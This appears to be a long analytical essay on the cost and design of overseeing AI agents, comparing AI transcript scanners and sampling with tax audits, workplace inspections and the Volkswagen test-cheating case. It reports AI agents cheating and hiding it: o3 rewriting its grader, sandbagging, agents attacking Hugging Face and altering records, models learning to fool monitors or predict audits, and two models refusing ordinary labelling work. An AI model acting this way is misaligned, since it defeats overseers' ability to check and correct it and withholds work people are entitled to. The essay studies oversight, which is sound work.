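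Dubois and colleagues also require the scanner to cite the passages behind its verdict. Scanners sometimes report things that are not in the transcript, and a person can check a cited passage in seconds.

### How large the savings are

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of having AI models score open-ended answers against a rubric. The simplest, a single rubric in a single prompt, did best. In several cases it was at least as accurate as human graders without expert knowledge, while using less than a thousandth of the time and money. But experts remained the standard of comparison, and an answer to a test question is far easier to judge than a long agent transcript.

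Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, measured more directly how much human review their tool saves. The tool is for overseers who don't yet know what to look for. It summarises each action an agent took, compares groups of runs, and shows a person the actions that are unusually common in one group. For three sets of records, they counted how many actions a person would have to inspect before reaching the first confirmed misbehaviour.

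| Set of records | Random order | With Hodoscope | With Hodoscope on cheaper AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| ImpossibleBench | 91 | 4 | 2 |
| SWE-bench | 29 | 3 | 4 |

The tool cut the work by a factor of 6 to 23. In the first row, that saves a person from reading five actions. Misbehaviour was common enough in these records for random reading to find it fairly soon, which would not be true of something that happens once in a million actions. The last column gives the price view more support, because cheap models did nearly as well as expensive ones.

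Setting up a scanner has its own cost. Dubois and colleagues labelled a quarter of their data by hand to validate theirs, using 400 samples, and they say nobody yet knows the right number. If *V* is the cost of building and validating a scanner, *n* the number of transcripts it reads before it needs validating again, and *s* the price of one reading, then each transcript costs

*V*/*n* + *s*

Suppose 400 labels take ten minutes each at $60 an hour, so the validation cost *V* is $4,000, and each reading costs 10 cents. An overseer with 1,600 transcripts pays $2.60 per transcript, while a company with 100,000 pays 14 cents. If the price of a reading fell 13-fold, the small overseer's cost would drop only to about $2.51. Dubois and colleagues advise revalidating the scanner whenever its underlying model changes, so anyone who upgrades often will pay *V* repeatedly. Cheaper computing helps large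 companies much more than it helps a small regulator with a new question every month.

Such a tool can make larger studies affordable. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by Transluce staff, examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. At half an hour per session, one person would have needed more than two years to read them all. The team instead had an AI model draft rubrics, edited them by hand, tried them on 100 random sessions, and checked the cases that the AI judge rated severe. A second model then argued against each severe verdict, and the team reviewed the disagreements. They found severe cases of two kinds of misbehaviour, each in about 2% of sessions.

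### Hard to find, easy to check

Cheaper reading may not be enough if AI systems become more capable and their failures harder to spot. Steinhardt argues that oversight can still keep ahead, because checking a failure is easier than finding one.

The gap makes it possible to train a specialised searcher, an AI model that writes inputs meant to bring out a certain failure. The system under examination responds to each input, and a judge scores the response against a rubric. Training then makes the searcher more likely to write inputs that draw high-scoring responses. Nobody has to label each attempt, so training can continue for as long as the computing budget allows. Transluce has run searches of this kind over more than 40 million tokens.

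Rare failures make the searcher harder to train. If a failure appears once in 100,000 responses, a searcher that makes 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance of seeing no failures and learning nothing. Schwettmann says Transluce partly solves this by drawing responses from a separate model that proposes candidates more likely to show the failure, then calculating a lower bound on how often the real system would produce it. The searcher then gets credit for getting closer to a failure before it finds one.

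If this works generally, an overseer would only need a model that is better at examining the other model, even if it is less capable overall. Universities and small nonprofits could then do first-rate oversight without building frontier models. Steinhardt thinks waiting for general-purpose models to become good overseers would take too long, since the systems that need overseeing would improve just as fast.

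The main direct evidence comes from 2024 work on neurons, the small units inside a neural network that become active in response to particular inputs. Transluce researchers had AI models describe when a neuron becomes active. Another model used each description to predict the neuron's activity on various texts, and the researchers scored the description by how well the predictions matched the real activity. They then trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on the best-scoring descriptions. It beat GPT-4 at describing neurons, though GPT-4 is a general-purpose model that Steinhardt thinks was probably about ten times larger.

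Specialisation did succeed here, but the task was unusually favourable because the researchers could measure each neuron's activity exactly. No such measure exists for whether an agent misled its user. GPT-4 also had no special training for the job and is now several generations old.

Later work gives the idea less support. Dubois and colleagues recommend the newest and most capable general models for scanners, because they follow complicated rubrics better. Transluce itself used general models from Anthropic and OpenAI to draft the rubrics, judge the sessions and challenge the verdicts in its study of 8,600 coding sessions. Hodoscope's results with cheaper models show that some oversight doesn't need the best model available, but those models were also general. None of this work compares a specialised overseer with an up-to-date general one. Practitioners seem to prefer general models, at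 least for reading transcripts. Specialisation looks more promising for searching, where a model can be trained against a score.

### Failures that are hard to check, and systems that adapt

A reader of Steinhardt's argument asked about failures that nobody can easily verify, such as cheating subtle enough to fool expert programmers, or a model deliberately doing poor work on safety research. Steinhardt replied that complicated behaviour should break down into simpler, verifiable parts, so a good enough assistant could check the parts and how they fit together.

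That may work for a complicated action, but it helps less with something the agent failed to do. In Transluce's coding study, the judges could sometimes catch an agent that had left out an important fact, but only by checking the entire transcript. For similar reasons, the team decided not to measure laziness. They also could not always tell how much a skipped test mattered, because they had the transcript but not the full code.

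Checking may also get harder as AI improves. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI agents may make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers could miss even when the correction would be simple, and may rely on arguments that people cannot follow. This warning is about AI systems doing safety research, which is much harder to check than a claim that a program passed its tests. *Confirmation bias* (2026) includes a reanalysis closer to everyday oversight. It reexamines experiments that had seemed to show that simple methods let people check the work of more capable models, and finds that the people probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

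Another objection is that a trained searcher may learn to exploit its judge. Steinhardt replied that the neuron descriptions were tested against real activity, not an AI judge's opinion. Steinhardt conceded that some gaming was probably still happening, because a description could suit the model that made the predictions, but said that in spot checks the descriptions with higher scores did seem better. This is a reasonable defence of the neuron work, but it doesn't cover searches for bad behaviour, where the judge usually is an AI model. If a searcher exploits that judge, it will report failures that aren't real, and people will have to spend time discarding them.

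The model may also adapt to its overseer. If a developer uses the overseer's verdicts in training, the model may learn to deceive the overseer instead of behaving better. Steinhardt hopes a sufficiently powerful overseer would catch this, and adds that overseers can be much smaller than frontier models, which makes them less likely to develop strange behaviour of their own. The reader answered that a capable model might learn to fool even an overseer with superhuman judgement. Developers could use the overseer only for audits, which would give the model less chance to learn its weaknesses, but they would lose much of the overseer's value. Steinhardt agreed with most of the reader's worry about training against an overseer, and suggested that developers might do better to find which training data cause a behaviour and change those data. This is more a research direction than an answer, and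 it would add to the cost of each repair.

### What would count against the view

The clearest test of this view is inside AI companies, where price should matter more than access because a developer already holds its own transcripts and needs nobody's permission to read them. If the price of reading falls 13-fold in a year and developers spend less on oversight, without reviewing a larger share of their agents' work or asking harder questions, then price was not what held them back. An increase in the share reviewed would support the view, provided nothing else explained it. OpenAI extended its monitoring in 2026, but this is weak evidence either way because it followed a break-in and an outside inspection.

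The view also predicts that, as prices fall, more customers will ask for evidence about deception and poor judgement over long tasks. If they keep buying only checks for offensive language and compliance, the market that Steinhardt expects will not have developed.

Developers could also publish how quickly they fix the confirmed failures that cheap tools report to them, and what share they fix. A share near the 13% for methane alerts would mean that most warnings from cheaper detection had gone unread or unanswered.

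The argument about specialised overseers needs a direct test. Researchers could plant failures in a large set of transcripts and in a working system, then give a specialised overseer and a current general model the same budget to find them. If the general model consistently found more, oversight would improve only as fast as the models that need overseeing. Oversight could still become cheaper, because general models are getting cheaper, but small groups would depend on the leading AI companies for their tools.

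## The view that a few well-chosen questions are enough

An overseer who needs only a few answers can spend a lot on each one. Auditors approve large companies' accounts after examining a small fraction of the entries, and the US tax agency audits fewer than one return in a hundred. People who hold this view expect the same methods to work on AI transcripts. A well-drawn sample can indicate what the unread records probably contain, and the chance of being checked can deter some misconduct.

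### How accountants choose what to check

Financial auditors first decide how large an error must be to count as material, meaning that it could reasonably change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Many auditors start from a rule of thumb, such as 5% of pre-tax profit. At a company with $100 million in pre-tax profit, they would look for errors that add up to about $5 million or more.

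Auditors then pick entries to examine. The international standard on audit sampling, ISA 530, requires that every item have some chance of selection, and that auditors project the errors they find onto the whole. If a random 1% of entries contains $2,000 of errors, the auditor has to estimate about $200,000 of errors in the full set. AS 2315, the equivalent for companies listed in the US, has similar rules. Both standards allow auditors to use statistical sampling or to rely more on their own judgement. In statistical sampling, auditors select items at random and use probability theory to measure the risk of a wrong conclusion.

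Auditors rarely treat all entries alike. In one common method, every dollar has the same chance of selection, so a $100,000 invoice is about a hundred times as likely to be picked as a $1,000 one. Auditors may also check all the largest entries and any that look odd. Auditing standards on fraud require them to include some checks that the company's staff can't predict.

In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) draw on this tradition to argue that governments should require professional audits of AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a set of AI Assurance Levels, which would help standardise what auditors can conclude from different audits.

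Materiality, the threshold above which an error matters, is the hardest part of auditing to apply to AI oversight. Errors in accounts are all measured in money, and auditors can often work out the largest possible error, because a company can't overstate a $1,000 asset by more than $1,000. Failures of AI systems have no common unit, so nobody can say how many rude replies equal one leaked medical file, and no book value limits how much harm a failure in a transcript can do. An overseer therefore has to set an acceptable rate for each kind of failure.

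### How large a sample has to be

Let *p* stand here for the share of transcripts that contain a certain failure, and *s* for the recall of the check. The check will catch a failure in a randomly chosen transcript with probability *ps*, so the chance that it catches nothing in *n* transcripts is (1 − *ps*)ⁿ. An overseer who wants to be 95% sure of seeing at least one failure needs that chance to be 5%, which gives

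*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *ps*) ≈ 3/(*ps*)

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *ps*) is very close to −*ps* when *ps* is small. The table uses a recall of 0.8.

| How often the failure occurs | Transcripts needed | Cost at $1 each | Cost at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | About 190 | $190 | $1.90 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,750 | $3,750 | $37.50 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 375,000 | $375,000 | $3,750 |
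| 1 in 10 million | 37.5 million | $37.5 million | $375,000 |

The formula does not include the total number of transcripts. As long as the sample is a small part of the whole, a company with a billion transcripts can use the same sample size as a company with fifty million. More transcripts could overwhelm an overseer who tries to read everything, but they add no work for one who reads a sample, unless individual transcripts also get longer.

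The method needs very few sessions to find common failures. In its study of coding agents, Transluce found two kinds of severe misbehaviour, each in about 2% of sessions. A random sample of 190 sessions would probably have included at least one case of each. Transluce's 8,600 sessions also let it estimate the rates fairly precisely, with a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. With 190 sessions, the margin would be about 2 points, so the true rate might be close to zero or as high as 4%.

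Sampling might even have caught the Hugging Face attack. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents took part. If OpenAI launched 50,000 (a guess), then 1.4% of the transcripts contained part of the attack, and a random sample of about 270 would very likely have included at least one of them. Searching the sample would have cost about $7,000 at $26 per transcript, the upper estimate for one of METR's searches of a single transcript. But somebody would have had to draw the sample during those three days and act on the result, and OpenAI's staff had already failed to stop the tests after earlier alerts.

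The method works less well for rare, grave failures. Suppose an overseer reads 375,000 transcripts and finds no failures. The overseer can then be 95% confident that the failure occurs less than once in 100,000 transcripts. If a company's agents produce a million transcripts a day, there could still be almost ten failures a day. That may not matter much if the failure is skipping a test, but it would be a disaster if the failure is helping someone build a weapon. If the failure happens only once in a year's 365 million transcripts, a sample of 375,000 has less than a 0.1% chance of catching it. Even reading every transcript would catch it only 80% of the time.

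The required sample size depends as much on the check's recall as on the failure's rarity. If the check detects only one failure in ten, the sample needed for a one-in-100,000 failure grows from 375,000 to 3 million. If the check can't detect the failure at all, no sample is large enough.

Risk-weighted selection can help a great deal. Suppose ten transcripts in a million contain a grave failure, and nine of those ten are among the 10,000 transcripts in which an agent could make payments. The failure rate among those 10,000 is nearly one in a thousand, so the overseer needs to check only about 4,200 of them to be 95% sure of seeing a case. At $1 each, that costs $4,200 instead of $375,000. But the tenth failure is among the other 990,000 transcripts, and the overseer will almost certainly miss it. An overseer who samples only where trouble seems likely will also never learn if that guess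 was wrong, which is a good reason to spend part of the budget on random checks.

### Checks that deter

Sampling finds failures that have already happened, but the prospect of a check may prevent them. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that people weigh the gain from breaking a rule against the penalty they expect. A penalty deters them when

*q* × *F* > *G*

where *q* is the chance of getting caught, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain. If a company saves $1 million by skipping a safety test and the fine is $50 million, any chance above 2% is enough. Doubling the fine would let the regulator do half as many inspections, and a fine costs much less to raise than an inspector costs to hire.

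In practice, a regulator can't keep raising fines and cutting inspections, because no company can pay more than it owns and inspectors make mistakes. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models people who fake information to get a favorable automated decision, such as a loan approval. These people respond only to the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, as in Becker's rule. Because audits also wrongly accuse some honest people, the best amount of auditing in the model is the least that deters faking.

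In Robert Townsend's 1979 theory of costly state verification, a borrower knows how much a project earned, and the lender can find out only by paying for an inspection. In the basic version, the lender does best to accept a fixed repayment without question and inspect the books only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay. A regulator could copy this by accepting an AI company's routine reports and investigating the claims that save the company money, for example that an incident was too minor to need a fix. The analogy is weak in one respect, because a lender can count the repayment, but a regulator can't tell from a report of no incidents whether the company had none or didn't look for them.

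Overseers can also let other people tell them where to look. In 1984, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways the US Congress can watch government agencies. In "police patrols," Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. With "fire alarms," it gives citizens and interest groups the means to complain and then investigates their complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz thought that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms, because other people spend much of the time and money required and the complaints concern things that somebody cares about.

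Users and employees can report problems with AI systems. This works when a chatbot insults a customer, but it works badly when the victims can't see what happened. Someone whose data an agent has sent to a stranger, for example, may never find out.

### How two agencies ration their inspections

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) closed 497,621 audits in the year to September 2025, according to its *Data Book, 2025* (2026). It had examined 0.36% of the individual returns filed for the tax years 2015 to 2023. For people with incomes of $10 million or more, it had examined 7.9%, about 22 times the overall rate. The IRS picks returns by several methods, including random sampling and computer screening.

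The IRS also rations face-to-face audits, which are more expensive than audits by post. Only 19% of the audits closed in 2025 were face to face, but they led to $19.1 billion of the $26.8 billion in extra tax that examiners recommended. That is roughly $200,000 per face-to-face audit, compared with about $19,000 per audit by post.

The IRS also runs an automated check that covers far more people than its audits do, so these figures are weak evidence that a tax system can run on very few questions. In 2025 it received 4.5 billion records from employers and other third parties, and its computers compare such records with what taxpayers report. One matching programme closed 987,460 cases, about twice the number of audits, and added $5.9 billion in tax. Taxpayers can't alter a record that their employer has already filed, and this seems to matter more than the audit rate. The IRS has estimated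 misreporting at about 1% for wages, where employers report the income and withhold the tax, and at more than half for income that nobody else reports.

Tax enforcement is therefore closer to the two-stage monitoring that AI companies use than to a few well-chosen questions. Overseers of AI could copy the matching as well as the audits, by comparing an agent's account of its work with logs from the bank, shop or website it dealt with.

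Recent cuts at the IRS are a rough test of whether choosing audits well can make up for doing fewer of them. CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35 percent in FY 2025* reports that the agency lost about 36% of its examination and collection staff between fiscal year 2024 and January 2026. New audits of individuals fell by 30% between fiscal 2024 and 2025, and audit revenue fell by 35%, from $10.0 billion to $6.5 billion. If the agency had dropped only its least productive audits, revenue should have fallen by a smaller percentage than the number of audits. The comparison is loose, because the revenue also comes from companies and from audits that began in earlier years, but it gives no sign that the IRS could raise as much money with fewer audits.

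Workplace safety inspectors depend much more on alarms. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, or OSHA, divides its inspections into planned visits to dangerous industries and visits that follow a complaint, an injury or a referral.

| OSHA inspections | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 17,170 | 13,962 | −19% |
| After a complaint, injury, referral or similar | 17,455 | 16,311 | −7% |
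| **Total** | **34,625** | **30,273** | **−13%** |

The number of inspectors fell from 846 in February 2024 to 736 in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). The loss of staff probably explains much of the drop in visits. Planned visits fell nearly three times as fast as the others, and an agency can postpone a planned visit more easily than one prompted by a death. An AI overseer short of staff would face the same pressure and would probably give up random checks first, even though only random checks can find failures that nobody has reported.

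David Keeling, the head of OSHA, says in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority* that he will judge success by the injuries and illnesses his agency prevents, not by the number of inspections it does. Prevention is a better measure but much harder to observe. Neither agency's figures show how much misconduct its inspections deter.

### A test that Volkswagen could recognise

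A few checks are of little use if the party being checked knows exactly what they will be. US regulators used to approve new cars based mainly on laboratory tests, in which a car ran on rollers and followed a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software for its diesel cars that detected the test from signs such as a steering wheel that never turned. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. Running the same test more often would not have exposed the cheating.

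In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, paid for the work, which cost less than $100,000 according to press accounts. Two of the cars were Volkswagens, and both had met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, depending on the route.

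Here one good question revealed more than years of routine testing had. The engineers asked whether the cars behaved on the road as they did in the laboratory, which the official test could not show. But after they published their results in May 2014, regulators still needed another 16 months, more tests and a threat to withhold approval of the next year's models before Volkswagen admitted what the software did. In January 2017 the company agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties.

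Some AI evaluators already try to keep their tests unpredictable. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, which holds questions in reserve so that it can rotate them. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* analyses what happens if an AI system can't tell whether a task is real or a test. In theory, a system with bad aims will then sometimes reveal itself during a test, and will sometimes behave well on real tasks in case they are tests.

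Secrecy matters for sampling as well as for testing. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) proves that a random audit gives an unbiased estimate of how often an agent breaks the rules only if the agent can't tell beforehand which actions the auditor will check. If it can tell, auditing a larger share of its actions doesn't remove the bias.

### When an agent can hide what it did

*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, by the economists Gans and Holden (2026), adds concealment to Becker's rule. In their model, an agent can do a task as authorised or take a forbidden shortcut. If it takes the shortcut, it also chooses how hard to try to hide it, perhaps by rewriting its command history or using a part of the system that keeps fewer logs. The company that provides the agent commits to choosing among evaluators at random and sets the penalty. The agent knows the odds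 and does whatever scores best.

Becker's rule has a practical limit with people, who can be penalized only up to what they have to lose. That limit largely disappears with an AI agent, because the company writes the agent's training objective and can make the penalty as large as it likes.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of more auditing. Three agents could gain 3, 6 and 30 points from a shortcut, and the penalty for getting caught is 40 points. An audit catches the shortcut 90% of the time if an agent takes it openly. An agent can give up 5 points to hide the shortcut, which lowers the chance that an audit catches it to 20%.

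| | Company audits 10% of runs | Company audits 30% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of an open shortcut | 3.6 points | 10.8 points |
| Expected cost of a hidden shortcut | 5.8 points | 7.4 points |
| Agents that still cheat | Those that gain 6 and 30, openly | The one that gains 30, in hiding |
| Chance of catching an agent that cheats | 9% | 6% |

Tripling the audits deters one more agent, but it also makes hiding worthwhile for the agent that still cheats, whose chance of getting caught falls by a third. The paper's central result is that more frequent audits deter some violations and make the rest better hidden. An overseer who saw fewer violations after increasing the audits could not tell how much of the drop came from deterrence and how much from hiding.

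A larger penalty can solve this problem as long as some evidence survives. The agent that gains 30 points keeps 25 after hiding the evidence, so the company needs an expected penalty above 25. With a penalty of 40, even auditing every run gives an expected penalty of only 8, because each audit has a 0.2 chance of leading to the penalty. With a penalty of 2,000, auditing a little over 6% of runs is enough, and a larger penalty would allow still fewer audits.

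But if hiding removes all the evidence, an agent that hides a shortcut loses 5 points regardless of the penalty or how many runs the company audits, so both of the agents that gain more than 5 points will cheat. Gans and Holden conclude that the company must then protect its records, make hiding harder or reduce what agents gain by cheating, for instance by giving credit to an agent that stops.

Rare audits also work poorly if the agent can find out which runs will be audited. Suppose the agent that gains 30 points by cheating loses 3 points each time it checks whether a run will be audited. It can then cheat only on runs without an audit, so its average gain per run is 30 points times the share of those runs, minus 3 points. The company would have to audit 90% of runs to make this unprofitable. Raising the penalty would not help, because the agent never risks it. Rare audits with severe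 penalties, which seem to take the least effort, are therefore also the most exposed to an agent that can learn the schedule.

Gans and Holden apply the model to the Hugging Face case. A large majority of the tasks mentioned on the message board had not been solved by any OpenAI model before. Stopping earned nothing, and the worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which would only lose them the credit for the task. Trying to cheat was therefore never worse for them than stopping. The agents also had reason to learn about the grader, because it was fixed in advance. Evidence of the main violation survived their attempts to alter their records, so what failed in this case was the penalty and the predictable grader, both of which OpenAI controlled.

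The explanation fits the case well, but Gans and Holden built the model after the event and with it in mind. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that the result is a theoretical prediction, not a measured failure rate.

Other theoretical results are more encouraging about auditing. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies how an agency should spread its audits over people who claim benefits or credit and may lie about their circumstances. Each audit has a cost. The agency announces how likely it is to audit each kind of claim, and the claimants respond in whichever stable way is worst for the agency. Das and colleagues give a fast method for finding audit rates as close to optimal as the agency wants.

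In this model, a false claim is worth its payment minus the audit rate times the penalty, so a lie becomes worthless when the audit rate equals the payment divided by the penalty. Das and colleagues mention that a driver in Virginia who evades a toll must pay the toll plus a fee of up to $100. At the full fee, the state would have to catch about 5% of people who evade a $5 toll but 17% of those who evade a $20 toll, because the penalty grows by a smaller proportion than the toll. Chinese fines for unlicensed exports are five to ten times the illicit turnover, so catching 10% to 20% of violations would be enough for deals of any size.

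Das and colleagues also find that making audits cheaper or penalties larger can only help the agency. Gans and Holden reach a less reassuring result because their agents can hide, while an audit in the benefits model always exposes a lie. That assumption is reasonable for a bank balance, which an official can confirm with the bank. For an AI agent, it holds only if the agent can't change the records of what it did. Even then, the benefit of more checks depends on who reviews the results. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) warn that partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence.

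*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), which studies AI agents that must justify their proposals, reaches a conclusion similar to that of Das and colleagues. Limited random checks can be enough to keep the agents honest, provided the overseer also rejects any proposal that nobody can verify. Missing evidence then counts against the agent, although this rule would also block some useful work.

### Companies fear fines, but models may not

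All these theories depend on someone caring about the penalty. A company does care, because it can lose money, customers and its licence to operate, and its managers can be deterred by what happened to Volkswagen. If an audit is meant to make AI companies test and monitor their systems properly, Becker's rule applies to them much as it does to any other firm.

A deployed model pays no fines, and finding a failure does not by itself change the model. The chance of an audit could still affect its behavior in two ways. Its developer might train it with penalties for misconduct that a monitor detects, so that it learns to avoid such misconduct. Or the model might work out during a task that someone is likely to check, and act accordingly.

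*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that training with penalties can backfire. Suppose an agent can't solve a task honestly, and the monitor catches hidden cheating less often than open cheating. If the difference is larger than the extra cost of hiding, the penalty makes hidden cheating more rewarding than open cheating. To stop all cheating by withholding the reward, the monitor must catch hidden cheating with a probability above 1 − *c* − *k*, where *k* is the cost of cheating and *c* the extra cost of hiding it, both as shares of the reward. If each is 5%, the monitor must catch more than 90% of hidden cheating. Few sampled audits could come close, since an auditor who reads 1% of transcripts catches at most 1% of the cheating.

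Larger fines can make up for this in Hochberg's model, but only if the monitor flags hidden cheating more often than honest work, and in one example the fine must be more than 8.7 times the reward. Like Gans and Holden, Hochberg finds more promise in changing what the agent can gain, by removing the reward for cheating or by rewarding an honest report that a task is impossible. OpenAI has said it will do something close to rewarding such reports. It has also decided not to use its misalignment monitors as a deterrent. It leaves the training rewards of flagged runs unchanged because penalising them might teach models to hide.

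Some evidence suggests that models act on expected gains and expected checks. Researchers at Harvard Business School told AI agents to maximize profit in a simulated vending machine business, and the agents committed a broad range of misconduct without being told to, according to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026). The agents in the Hugging Face case expected a check that did not exist and put great effort into defeating it, so the prospect of oversight led them to more concealment and more attacks.

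Other behaviour in the same case is hard to explain by gains and penalties. *Joshua Gans über den HuggingFace-Incident* (Weiß, 2026) quotes an August 2026 post in which Gans wrote that some agents had sacrificed themselves for the common good, though nothing known about their rewards favoured this. He didn't think any theory could explain it. If he is right, nobody can yet set an audit rate for AI agents as confidently as a tax agency can for taxpayers. For now, the case for deterrence is much stronger for companies than for models.

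A few good questions can reveal more about AI than about taxpayers, because copies of a model share the same weights and so the same faults. Catching one tax evader reveals little about the neighbours, but a confirmed failure in one copy of a model suggests that every other copy could fail in a similar situation. Similarly, testing two Volkswagens was enough to expose a problem in about 480,000 American cars because they all ran software written for the same purpose.

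Finding no problem is less informative than finding one. Copies of a model work with different instructions, tools and users, and most of the agents in OpenAI's test did not attack Hugging Face. An overseer who checks a model in a hundred ordinary situations learns little about what it would do if it had an impossible task and access to a message board.

Shared faults also make a query worth more. In the earlier example, a query about leaking customer data was worth up to $12,000 to a company that stood to lose $2 million. If fifty companies use the same model in the same way, and one finding would let the developer fix the leak for all of them, the query is worth up to $600,000 to the group. No single customer should pay $15,000 for the answer, but that would be cheap for the developer, an insurer or a regulator acting for all fifty.

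## The view that human attention is the limit

METR's investigators finished at OpenAI with more analysis than they could read. People who see human attention as the main limit on oversight expect this to become normal. An hour of a skilled reviewer's time does not get 13 times cheaper in a year, so as AI auditors answer more questions for less money, the shortage becomes one of human time to check the answers and act on them. How bad the shortage gets depends largely on how many answers are false alarms.

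### What AI auditors catch

MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) is METR's collection of transcripts from leading AI models working on two of its benchmarks, HCAST and RE-Bench. In October 2025, METR had people label some of the transcripts for misbehaviour, then tested how well AI auditors could find the same cases.

A year later, the political scientists Hall and Thompson reran the tests in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026). They used two of METR's original auditors, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano, and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. A reworded prompt might have avoided the refusals, but Hall and Thompson stayed close to METR's wording so that the results would be comparable.

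OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that, with the false-positive rate set at 5%, the strongest auditors caught up to 98% of the reward hacking (cheating on a task's scoring), a rate GPT-5 reached, and 71% to 81% of the sandbagging (hiding an ability).

All the auditors caught one case in which OpenAI's o3 model changed the scoring function for its own task so that every submission would pass. The model had to build a system to solve a programming contest problem, and it found that it shared a software library with the grader. It wrote in its reasoning that the change would give it a score of 100%, which must have made the auditors' job easier. The auditors missed some subtler cases.

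The sandbagging figure is less reliable because the cases were artificial. Researchers typically told a model to sabotage its task and then edited those instructions out of its reasoning. A model that hid its abilities without being told to might leave different traces.

Hall and Thompson also added a second dataset of risky things that agents did while working for real users. They conclude that AI auditors are not yet feasible where catching nearly every case is very important, because trying to do so produces too many false alarms. But they think the auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common a kind of misbehaviour is.

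OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%, which reviewers could tolerate. But an auditor with 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would reach that precision only if about one transcript in 30 contained misbehaviour. Serious failures are probably much rarer in ordinary use.

### Fifty-one false alarms for each real failure

Suppose a company has a million transcripts and one in a thousand contains a failure. An auditor with 98% recall flags 980 of the 1,000 bad transcripts. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 49,950. Reviewers then have 50,930 flags to check, of which fewer than 2% are real. At ten minutes each, that takes about 8,500 hours, or nearly a year's work for five people. If the company produces a million transcripts a day, it needs more than a thousand reviewers.

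Raising recall from 98% to 100% would hardly help, because it would find only 20 more failures and remove none of the false alarms. The table shows the effect of lowering the false-positive rate instead, with recall kept at 98%.

| False-positive rate | Flags to check | Share that are real | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,930 | 2% | 8,490 |
| 1% | 10,970 | 9% | 1,830 |
| 0.1% | 1,979 | 50% | 330 |

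In practice, recall would drop too, because an auditor that flags fewer harmless transcripts usually lets more failures through.

Test results can hide this problem. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often AI monitors miss misbehaviour and how often they raise false alarms, using 3,010 samples that pair bad behaviour with harmless behaviour. This is a sensible way to compare monitors. But the auditor in the example would have a precision of 95% on an evenly divided test, and a buyer who saw only that number would expect much higher precision than the auditor would have in deployment.

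False alarms matter less to someone who only wants to know how common a failure is, because known error rates can be subtracted out:

estimated rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example, the auditor flags 5.093% of transcripts. Subtracting 5% and dividing by 0.93 gives the correct rate, 0.1%, without anyone having to read the 50,930 flagged transcripts.

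This supports Hall and Thompson's conclusion, but only for fairly common failures. Suppose the company believes the false-positive rate is 5% when it is really 5.1%. If 10% of transcripts contain the failure, the estimate is 10.1%, which is close enough for almost any purpose. If only 0.1% contain it, the estimate is 0.21%, more than twice the true rate. With a real false-positive rate of 4.9%, that estimate would be slightly below zero. Nobody is likely to know an auditor's false-positive rate on new transcripts to within a tenth of a percentage point, so people have to check at least some of the flags for rare failures. Transluce did a version of this in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*.

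### How more detection can leave harm unchanged

A shortage of reviewers also affects how companies respond to a regulator. Jin and colleagues model a regulator that invests in detection and a firm that decides whether to do something harmful but profitable. If the regulator catches and punishes the firm, the firm can stop, or it can pay to redesign the activity so that it does the same harm but looks different. The regulator then has to detect it again.

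Because penalties are limited, the model has three stable outcomes. The firm may comply from the start, do harm until the regulator recognises it and then stop, or keep redesigning indefinitely. Better monitoring can move a firm from endless redesign to stopping once caught, but only if the regulator's investment passes a threshold.

A simplified example with invented figures shows where the threshold comes from. A firm earns $100,000 a month from a harmful practice. It pays a $200,000 fine each time the regulator recognises the practice, and a redesign costs $300,000. Redesigning is worthwhile if the new version will earn more than the $500,000 needed to cover the redesign and the next fine, which means going unrecognised for more than five months.

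| Months to recognise each version | Profit or loss from a redesign | What the firm does | Cases for the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | +$700,000 | Keeps redesigning | One a year |
| 6 | +$100,000 | Keeps redesigning | Two a year |
| 4 | −$100,000 | Stops when caught | One in total |
| 1 | −$400,000 | Never starts | None |

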